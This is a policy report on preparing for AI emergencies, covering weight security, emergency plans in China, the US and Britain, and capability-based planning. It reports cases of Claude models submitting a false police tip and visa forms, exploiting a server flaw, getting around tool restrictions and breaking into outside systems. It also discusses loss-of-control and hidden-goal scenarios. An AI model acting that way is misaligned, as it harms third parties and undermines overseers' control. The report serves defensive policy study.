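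Eight months can help defenders a lot if they use the time. After the discoveries about encryption, eight large technology companies urged everyone to move to newer methods. A thief who stole the models that made those discoveries might be able to repeat them before banks and governments had finished moving. Securing the weights gives defenders more time, but it can't replace a decision about which models are too dangerous to publish. Once one developer has released a model with a given ability, protecting other developers' models with the same ability achieves little.

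### Power for the people with access

Security measures also affect who can use a model. If a company keeps its most capable system on an isolated network, a few dozen employees may have access to capabilities that no customer, journalist or regulator can examine. One danger is a secret loyalty, a hidden objective that makes a model serve a particular person or group. *AI Integrity (2026)*, a report on this threat and other hidden tampering, treats secure infrastructure as only one of four defences. The others are checking the training data, testing the finished model and limiting what it can do in case the tests miss something.

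Some SL5 controls restrain insiders. Critical operations require two authorised people, so a single employee could not easily alter the weights in secret. But the rule is much weaker against a chief executive who can give orders to both. In the current draft, the company's own security chief or site manager also certifies that the building meets the standard.

Secrecy also makes outside checks harder. Anyone without the highest clearance, presumably including evaluators such as METR, would need a constant escort inside the secure rooms. Employees with access to the weights would accept restrictions that last after they leave, which could discourage some from reporting misconduct. Nevo's government-owned data centres would reduce the company's control but give more power to whoever controls the government.

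The weights still need protection from foreign intelligence agencies, since theft would only add another group with unchecked access. But these concerns are a reason to give some of the clearances to people outside the company, with the right to inspect the model and report what they find to a regulator or a court. A company that intends to allow this should decide on it while still designing the site and its vetting rules, because adding outsiders later would mean revising both.

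## Emergency response plans in China and the United States

If security measures fail and someone steals a model, or a model starts acting in ways its developer did not intend, somebody has to notice the problem, judge how serious it is, stop it and repair the damage. China has put AI into its national emergency plan and published guidance on how companies should respond. The United States has a new task force and has told companies to report incidents, but its plans for an AI emergency are still mostly proposals.

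The gap between China's and the United States' emergency planning for AI is smaller than it looks, because most of China's detailed rules concern harmful content and ordinary security failures. China's system has also never had to deal with an AI catastrophe.

### China's national plan

In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. It lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes the listing as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The paper defines an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions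 of dollars of damage, a much lower threshold than the 1,000 deaths in Britain's risk register.

Being on the list connects AI to an established emergency response system, though it doesn't tell anyone what to do. Since the early 2000s, China has handled natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics under a single framework that assigns responsibilities and lets the government move resources quickly. The Emergency Response Law, a central part of that framework, divides emergency management into four phases.

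The details for AI come from TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. It drafted emergency guidelines for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, and grade them on four levels of severity. The Emergency Response Law also uses four levels for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics, running from ordinary to especially major. The guidelines follow the law's phases too:

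- prevention and preparedness, in which a company invests in its response before anything goes wrong
- monitoring and early warning, in which it watches what goes into and comes out of its model, preferably automatically and in real time
- response and rescue, in which it acts quickly to deal with the emergency
- recovery and reconstruction, in which it reviews how well it responded.

These guidelines are not binding. The binding rules, in force since August 2023, require companies to register public-facing models that could influence opinion and to pass a security assessment before release. The assessment includes discrimination and whether a model upholds "core socialist values". A technical standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to test for, but a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon does not trigger any requirement. An earlier draft, from February 2024, had directed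 developers to pay attention to AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. The registration rules also seem to exclude models that a company uses only for its own research, although automated AI research would use such models.

Zhang and colleagues propose filling part of the gap with if-then commitments. Before registering a model, a company would have to write a frontier safety policy with several capability thresholds above the model's current level. It would also have to run tests for catastrophic risks along with the existing 31, perhaps using a set the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds or set them centrally.

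A legal requirement would probably change more in China than in the United States, because Chinese companies have done less voluntarily. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the promised framework by December 2025. In a separate survey of 13 Chinese developers, only three had published any risk evaluation results.

However, the proposal would do little for the last two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They also acknowledge that thresholds work only for dangers that someone has anticipated and can measure, and that companies may underreport the results of their own tests.

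China responded to a real but much smaller problem in early 2026, when an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down if they saw any. The episode suggests that the Chinese state can act fast where it controls the users, but it is weaker evidence of how well the state could deal with a model already running on private or foreign computers.

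### American proposals and a new task force

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US government's National Preparedness Report had not covered risks from AI at all. They worked through three scenarios: a powerful AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. For each one, they asked how the federal government would find out and what it could do.

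Their ten recommendations mostly aimed to give officials a chance to act early. The government would regularly interview employees at AI companies, station inspectors inside them as it does at nuclear plants, and staff a hotline with people who could recognise an AI emergency. A dedicated unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's national security advisers. The government would also have written plans with triggers for activating them, and hold regular drills.

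The loss-of-control scenario begins with a company whose AI has made its research two to three times as fast and whose next model makes it ten times as fast. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call. The scenario seemed speculative in 2024, but its starting point no longer does. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its own research just under twice as fast.

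The White House adopted a few modest ideas of this kind in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan recommended that NIST work with industry on standards and equipment for teams that respond to AI failures, and that the cybersecurity agency CISA add AI to the playbooks federal agencies use after a breach. These steps would help an agency whose own AI system had failed or been hacked. The plan did not create an emergency unit or put inspectors inside companies.

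On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the AI industry. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A few days later, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

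The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It has a 120-day deadline (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which falls in mid-February 2027 if the count began when the charter was adopted. Its members are senior enough to coordinate departments, one of the jobs Wasil and colleagues wanted an emergency unit to do. The task force will still need technical staff to forecast capabilities and investigate incidents.

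The task force took its first action before it adopted the charter. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test.

### Detecting an incident

The visa applications were one of several such cases. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had taken several kinds of unintended action on real websites, including some belonging to federal, state and local agencies. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

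One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). On a page about an unsolved killing, the model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that quotes the company's report.

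The police website flagged the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the model had sent it. The police described this as a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip and called the delay "unacceptable".

The false tip was a small incident, but neither Philadelphia nor the federal government could have discovered its cause without Anthropic. The police who received the tip had no way of knowing that an AI had written it. Anthropic had records of what its model did, but didn't notice the problem for weeks.

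More serious incidents have taken longer to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 test records. The scan missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering records to share with the evaluators at METR.

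Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Few governments could match this effort, but it took place months after the events and relied on an Anthropic model to check the behaviour of Anthropic models. Preparations for METR's review also turned up an incident that the company's first search had missed, which is a good argument for the resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues proposed.

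RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that detection in general depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that there is no agreement on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and keep track of large computing resources. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, may have no developer monitoring them at all. TC260's advice to monitor a service in real time does not help once a model is running on someone else's machine.

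The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure by directing AI companies to secure their systems (IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)), and the task force told them to report incidents. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary, describes reporting as mandatory but adds that the administration has not specified penalties or an enforcement process. Companies therefore have less reason to report embarrassing incidents than they would under a statute with fines. A duty to report also would not have made Anthropic notice the Philadelphia tip sooner.

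### Deciding whether it is an emergency

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over AI should trigger an emergency response. China's guidelines give companies and officials a common scale of four severity levels, but they don't connect the levels to dangerous capabilities. The United States has no comparable scale for AI that applies across the whole government.

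Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, have proposed a way to decide. Their framework is for incidents that might need an international response, and it puts eight questions in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do the rules exclude this kind of incident, as they often exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights get out, or did the developer lose control?
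4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, officials should assess them as a group.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and is the harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems may share?

Depending on the answers, officials can escalate the incident by coordinating with other countries, issue an alert to share information or offer help, or discard the incident if no international response is needed.

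A yes to the third question leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. They reason that a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but cannot see what that person does next. By the time anyone can confirm the harm, it may be too late to prevent it. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also require companies to report some incidents, but mostly only after harm has occurred.

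The Philadelphia tip would probably lead to an alert under this framework. AI caused it, and no exclusion applies. The third question is harder to answer because the model did something Anthropic had not intended, but Anthropic could still stop it at any time. The tip did no severe harm and did not cross a border, but it probably shares a root cause with the visa applications and the other forms, because in each case a model with access to the live internet did more than Anthropic expected. Officials who assessed the cases together would see a weakness that other companies' agents might also have. By this logic, the White House was right to respond to incidents that had done almost no damage.

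Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents. It escalated five, including a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Claude, produced alerts for two, and discarded three. One of the three was an alleged ricin poisoning plot in India, discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That may be reasonable for a plot the police have already stopped. But during an attack, investigators might not know for days whether the attacker had used a model, and because the framework starts with that question, it could delay the response.

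The framework was also hard to apply to harm that builds up gradually. At the peak of one incident, people used the chatbot Grok to create about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. No single image would count as severe, so the incident qualified for escalation only when the images were grouped. Even then, it scored three out of five in several categories of harm and no higher in any, so escalation depended partly on the assessors' judgement. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. It would be useful for officials from several governments to apply the framework's questions to the same incident independently.

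Somebody also needs the authority to make the decision. In the United States, that would presumably be the Super Intelligence Force or the president. A hotline or reporting rule will not help much if the person who receives the call spends the first day finding out which agency is in charge. For this reason, Wasil and colleagues called in 2024 for a clearer division of responsibilities. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that Boudreaux and colleagues, in a second RAND report from 2025, argue for starting such planning urgently and give a first outline of the institutions and governance it would require.

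### Containing it

Containment was easy for Anthropic because the models were running on systems it controlled, so it needed nobody's permission to act. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and said it would keep it off until its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these".

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch", a way to shut down advanced AI systems. The idea has bipartisan support and some industry backing, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems (Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*).

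Support for a shutdown switch and doubts about it are both reasonable, because they concern different tasks. A company can cut off a model in its own data centre, and a law could require it to build and test a way to do this. But neither the company nor Congress can switch off stolen copies or open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Somani and colleagues warn that even ordinary containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so a switch also depends on detecting the problem in time.

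If an AI system were running where its developer could not control it, governments would have to act on the infrastructure it depends on. Gruetzemacher sets out three levels of response and distinguishes deliberate from accidental loss of control. Loss of control is deliberate when the system works against the people trying to stop it. It might happen accidentally if many trading or logistics agents interacted too quickly for anyone to supervise.

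| Level | If the system is resisting control | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI systems used against it | Automatic kill switches, confinement, human approval at checkpoints |
| 1 | Shutdown of parts of the network, removal of computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing |
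| 2 | Shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power and factories | Shutdowns in several countries at once, separation of infrastructure across borders |

The measures for accidents resemble the automatic trading halts that take effect when a stock market falls too fast. Gruetzemacher argues that governments could introduce these measures now with fairly little political difficulty, since they work briefly and reset quickly. The measures against a hostile system need high-level human authorisation, and the most extreme ones could kill people. A long power cut, for example, would stop medical equipment and disrupt food supplies. Another RAND report from 2025, by Vermeer, examines global options that include shutting down the internet and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a huge area.

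Whether such a step is justified depends on how likely the emergency is to be real and how likely the step is to work. Suppose a national shutdown would kill 5,000 people and the catastrophe would kill 5 million. If the shutdown is certain to succeed, it saves lives on average when the chance of a real emergency is above 1 in 1,000. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding, perhaps because copies of the system are running abroad, the chance of a real emergency has to be above 1 in 100. Officials would have to make this judgement quickly, from incomplete evidence, and probably with advice from the company whose model was involved.

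Gruetzemacher therefore strongly emphasizes making shutdowns less harmful. If hospitals had more backup power and cities had larger food reserves, a shutdown might cause 500 deaths instead of 5,000, and officials could justify it with a tenth of the evidence. These preparations would also help in a storm or a war, so even people who think AI will never escape human control have a reason to support them. Gruetzemacher's claim that the response should still work when detection works poorly is much less convincing, because cutting off a system's power does no good if nobody knows that it has escaped or where it is running.

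The legal basis for an American shutdown is uncertain. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Congress granted that power long before the internet, and it is not clear that the power covers a data centre or a model that nobody is controlling. A president who relied on it might have to defend the order in court during the emergency. The Lieu and Moran bill would help with the easier part of the problem by making sure that companies can stop their own systems.

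China's government has more direct power over domestic companies and networks than the US government does, and it used some of that power against OpenClaw. Its Emergency Response Law already has a phase for response and rescue, but the steps officials should take to contain a runaway model are less developed. Zhang and colleagues recommend suspending access to the model, including inside the company, and having data centre operators cut off the hardware it is using. These measures would not stop copies running outside China.

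An international incident might require both governments to act within hours. Wasil and colleagues recommend a way for countries to warn each other quickly. Gruetzemacher points out that shutting down a system abroad requires either the other country's cooperation or a violation of its sovereignty. A warning without a prior agreement could easily look like a trick or a threat.

### Recovering

Gruetzemacher argues that even after a system is contained, officials should eliminate the threat before they lift the emergency measures, because otherwise the incident could start again. For an accident, this may mean finding and disabling whatever made the systems behave badly. If the system was resisting control, it could be extremely difficult to prove that no working copy is left. Officials would face growing pressure to restore power and communications, and they have no agreed test for when it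 is safe to do so.

Anthropic at least made better monitoring a condition for restoring internet access, but it decides for itself whether it has met that condition. For a larger incident, an outside body should probably make that decision, as aviation regulators do before a grounded aircraft flies again.

The American government has plenty of experience rebuilding after disasters, but its main disaster law, the Stafford Act, was not written for disasters caused by AI. The act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A cyberattack that destroyed financial records might not qualify, although presidents have interpreted the law broadly, including during the Covid-19 pandemic. China's plan avoids this problem by listing AI security alongside other hazards.

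As part of recovery, Zhang and colleagues recommend blameless investigations, which look for the causes of a failure without punishing the people involved, followed by regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. Aviation uses this approach because pilots and engineers are more honest about mistakes when they don't expect to lose their jobs. Gomez and colleagues note that no binding AI rules require companies to report near misses.

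The Super Intelligence Force took a different tone in October, when it warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The government has good reason to be firm with a company whose model filed visa applications. But Anthropic disclosed these incidents itself, and most of what the public knows about AI systems acting on their own comes from such disclosures. If companies expect to be punished for what they report but not for failing to look for incidents, some will look less carefully. A better rule would punish concealment and long delays in reporting more severely than the incidents themselves.

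### The companies' "day after" exercises

AI companies have also been preparing for an emergency. On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, Curi reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

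OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

According to Curi, the planning is largely about politics. Executives expect a public revolt against AI and expect Congress to move quickly to restrict it, so they are concentrating on educating members of Congress first. They assumed that Democrats would be stronger after the November elections and would lead the effort to restrict AI. The exercises do include a search for worst-case scenarios, and a company may well have technical plans that it does not discuss with reporters. But a plan for handling Congress would not restore a water supply or specify whom a power company should call if an AI agent were inside its network.

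The political preparation may still matter a great deal. Executives told Curi that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but that they wanted to shape the policies leaders would turn to after a disaster. A Democratic aide pointed to the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 as times when the two parties cooperated. In both cases Congress passed enormous laws within weeks, with little time to develop new ideas. If an AI disaster has the same effect, Congress is likely to use whatever proposals are ready. The companies are preparing theirs, while the hotline, inspectors and emergency drills that Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 still need someone in government to turn them into a plan.

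## Britain's risk register and the test of government capabilities

Officials who want a plan for an AI emergency must compete for money and attention with colleagues planning for floods, power cuts and pandemics. In Britain this competition is unusually open, because the government publishes a ranked list of possible emergencies, the National Risk Register. It separately assesses whether departments could cope with them. AI fits badly into both exercises, and researchers have proposed a method that doesn't rank risks by likelihood.

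### How the ranking works

The register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 95 risks. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event they consider plausible, and expert panels challenge it. Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, on scales set out in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

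| Score | Chance of the scenario happening in the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

In Britain's risk register, a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill. The government estimates likelihood over two years for malicious risks such as terrorism, because those threats change quickly, and over five years for all other risks.

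The top impact score, 5, has no upper limit. Britain counts more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic, so an attack that kills 2,000 people gets the same score as one that kills 20 million. Ranking risks by these scores alone would give no extra weight to the worst events.

### Why AI has no score

Officials score only acute risks, the sudden events that need an emergency response. They treat AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually does damage, like climate change or antimicrobial resistance. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, describes 26 chronic risks without giving probabilities because, it says, their "systemic and enduring nature" makes the usual assessments less effective. Its four pages on AI cover biased outputs, job losses, fraud and disinformation, and mention that AI could help people design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks,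 but leave out loss of control.

The label "chronic" is accurate for job losses, but other harms from AI could be sudden. If a model copied itself out of a data centre, officials would need an emergency response within a day. In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He replied, in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's AI risk register included such scenarios. The July edition of the national register still treats AI as a chronic risk.

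This matters because much of the detailed planning is for acute risks. In its response to the Covid-19 public inquiry, the UK Government says the Cabinet Office has written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, including roughly when the Cabinet Office would take over the response from another department. A risk with no impact score presumably has no such plan.

Some of the danger from AI appears under other headings. Departments must show how AI could worsen the acute risks they are responsible for, and a biological attack would require much the same hospitals and vaccines whether or not the attacker had used a chatbot. Covering AI under other headings works less well for loss of control. The closest entry is a cyberattack, but a cyberattack usually has a person or state behind it that police or diplomats can pursue.

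Critics also blame the short horizon. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of a committee that had studied the system complained that officials rarely thought more than two years ahead and were biased against unlikely, high-impact risks. The two-year limit is a problem for AI-assisted attacks. If a country needs four years to build reserve vaccine production, identifying a danger two years ahead is two years too late. But a loss of control doesn't require a malicious person, so the five-year period would presumably apply, and many people in the industry expect a disaster sooner than that.

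According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the assessment also leaves out emerging risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. This threshold probably doesn't exclude AI either. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were more sceptical than the AI experts, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly over the 78 years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the threshold. The AI experts' estimate of 3% works out at about 1 in 2,600 a year.

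Over five years, these estimates come to 0.02% and 0.19%, so both would score 1 for likelihood. The register's scores would not show the disagreement that made such a difference to Jones's calculation of how much to spend. AI is therefore off the list mainly because it is classified as a chronic risk, and ministers could change that classification without settling any argument about probabilities.

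### The pandemic precedent

A high ranking on the risk register doesn't guarantee a good plan. An influenza pandemic topped the register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without feeling ill, as they could with Covid-19. The peer who opened the debate in the House of Lords (2023) recalled that an official had said other governments saw Britain's risk assessment as a "gold standard". The committee had also heard that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 had died.

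Officials were right to expect a pandemic, but they prepared for only one kind, influenza. Antiviral drugs made for influenza are little use against a coronavirus, whereas the ability to test a million people a week helps against either. Plans for AI could be too narrow in the same way. A plan for a foreign state stealing a model's weights would be of limited help if a company's own agent broke into a hospital network.

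*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report, acknowledges that the worst-case scenario was based on influenza and says planners now consider all five routes of transmission. The government has also held its largest ever pandemic exercise. These reforms are sensible, but they mostly prepare Britain for another pandemic.

In 2021, a Lords committee had recommended a broader approach. PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* summarises its report as advising the government to build general preparedness instead of trying to forecast separate risks. In 2020, better scenarios would not have been enough without funding for the capabilities they identified. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible for resilience, wrote in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* that years of underinvestment in public services had made the pandemic worse.

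### The Resilience Action Plan and the capabilities assessment

The government's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 is an attempt to move in this direction. It aims to keep assessing how resilient the country is, help the whole of society prepare, and strengthen the public bodies that respond to emergencies. Under its "all hazards" approach, the government prepares for effects that many emergencies share, such as a loss of power, whatever the cause. Each risk has one lead department.

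The most relevant part for AI is the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of whether the government could cope with its worst-case scenarios. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated "red team", supported by the Government Office for Science, looked for weaknesses. The Cabinet Office says it is dealing with the "systemic findings" but hasn't said what they are, so outsiders can't judge how ready Britain is.

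This assessment addresses a more useful question than the register does, because officials can check whether a capability exists without knowing how soon they will need it. But they check only against the scenarios in the government's planning assumptions. If those don't include an escaped AI model, the assessment won't show whether any department could stop one. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI emergency, and they found no named body responsible for working out which capabilities Britain would need.

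Some of this may improve. Officials are reviewing how they assess risks, with changes due from 2027. They are considering several scenarios for each risk, which would directly address the influenza mistake.

On 16 November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* said the government appeared "complacent" and warned that most plans cover a single emergency rather than several at once. This would be a serious weakness if attackers used AI to disrupt power, banks and telephones on the same day. The UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) recommends, among other things, a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience.

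### Five futures for 2030

British officials have considered sudden AI disasters in a separate exercise. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five scenarios that departments can use to test their policies. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", it continues, and AI matches most people at most mental tasks. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly everything from 2029, and systems with hidden goals gain significant control over critical infrastructure.

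The team built the first version of the scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how well countries cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. For 2026, the team made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty and rewrote the scenarios.

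The scenarios have no likelihoods attached because AI is a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities or collecting more data can't remove this kind of uncertainty. That seems too strong, since data can at least rule out some futures or make them look dated. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI in 2030 still has limited ability to produce new insights, but within six months of the scenario's publication, models were solving long-standing open problems in mathematics.

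Take-Off describes what the world might look like, but it doesn't list what a department should buy, whom it should hire or which powers it should request. Mengesha and colleagues try to supply that list.

### Planning by capability

Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do across many possible futures, rather than from the future it thinks most likely. American defence and homeland security planners already work this way. For example, officials can plan for an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud servers without knowing how likely that is. They can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to shut the servers down.

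Companies' if-then commitments don't settle these questions, because when a model crosses a company's threshold, only the company has committed to act. The government would still have to check whether the model had crossed the threshold, and step in if the company did nothing.

The choice of scenarios can easily distort the results. In the mid-2000s, the US government derived a list of capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. To avoid such distortion, Mengesha and colleagues set three questions for each type of threat, each with two possible answers, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, they ask whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. When several scenarios fit one combination, they prefer the more severe.

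They apply this to four types of threat. The other three are concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. The full grid would have 32 scenarios, but theirs has fewer, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the number is 28 or 29. They also list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means cutting off a model that is in use.

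A rater then considers each capability in each scenario, starting with three yes-or-no gates:

- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable (D):** could a competent government improvise it in time, without preparing specifically?
- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?

If the capability is applicable, the rater also scores it from 1 to 3 on two scales. Effectiveness (E) runs from making no difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) measures the harm done by using the capability. A score of 1 means that using it takes only money and effort, while 3 means that the harm lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger. Each scenario has a severity (S) of 1 for a national emergency, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for an existential one.

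A government can then rank the capabilities with whatever rule suits its aims. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability gets a point for every scenario where it is useful without doing severe harm. Under the "insurance" rule, it gets a point for every global or existential catastrophe in which it is useful and nothing could replace it:

no-regret score = number of scenarios where A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

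insurance score = number of scenarios where N = yes, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2

### The two rules on an invented example

Suppose a government is considering a permanent crisis team, the power to shut down data centres, and a reserve vaccine factory. The scenarios and ratings below are invented.

| Scenario | Crisis team | Data-centre shutdown | Vaccine factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on banks (S = 1) | E2, X1 | E2, X3 | Not applicable |
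| Tampering with a model that officials use (S = 1) | E2, X1 | E2, X2 | Not applicable |
| Engineered pandemic (S = 2) | E2, X1, necessary | Not applicable | E3, X1, necessary |
| Escaped model (S = 3) | E2, X1, necessary | E3, X3, necessary | Not applicable |
| **No-regret score** | **4** | **1** | **1** |
| **Insurance score** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

The crisis team ranks first under both rules, although it never changes the course of a crisis by itself. The shutdown is the most effective measure against an escaped model, but it doesn't earn a no-regret point in that case because it does severe harm. It earns its only no-regret point in the case of the tampered model, where officials could switch off a smaller part of the system.

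Side effects don't count under the insurance rule, so the shutdown gets a point for the escaped model. This is reasonable if the alternative is extinction. But the rule also covers global catastrophes that fall short of extinction, where a measure that killed more people than it saved would get the same point. A government can use the rule to decide which extreme powers to study, but ministers would need much stricter conditions before using one.

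Neither rule takes the Deployable gate into account. A capability that officials could improvise in an afternoon gets as many points as one that takes five years to build, even though only the second needs money now. A government would have to check capabilities against that gate before deciding where to start.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of their 65 capabilities. Coordinating government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, institutional coordination qualified in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model qualified in 32%, the highest share.

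Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, while biological scenarios required few. Raters also thought that governments could improvise less in a loss of control. The gap between what scenarios required and what a government could put together in time was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, against 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. This fits the pandemic experience, since health services and cybersecurity teams already exist, but no government has a department for dealing with AI models that escape human control.

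If a response really needs all 12 capabilities, it is very fragile. If each works nine times out of ten and failures are independent, all 12 work together only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If one is missing, the response fails however good the others are.

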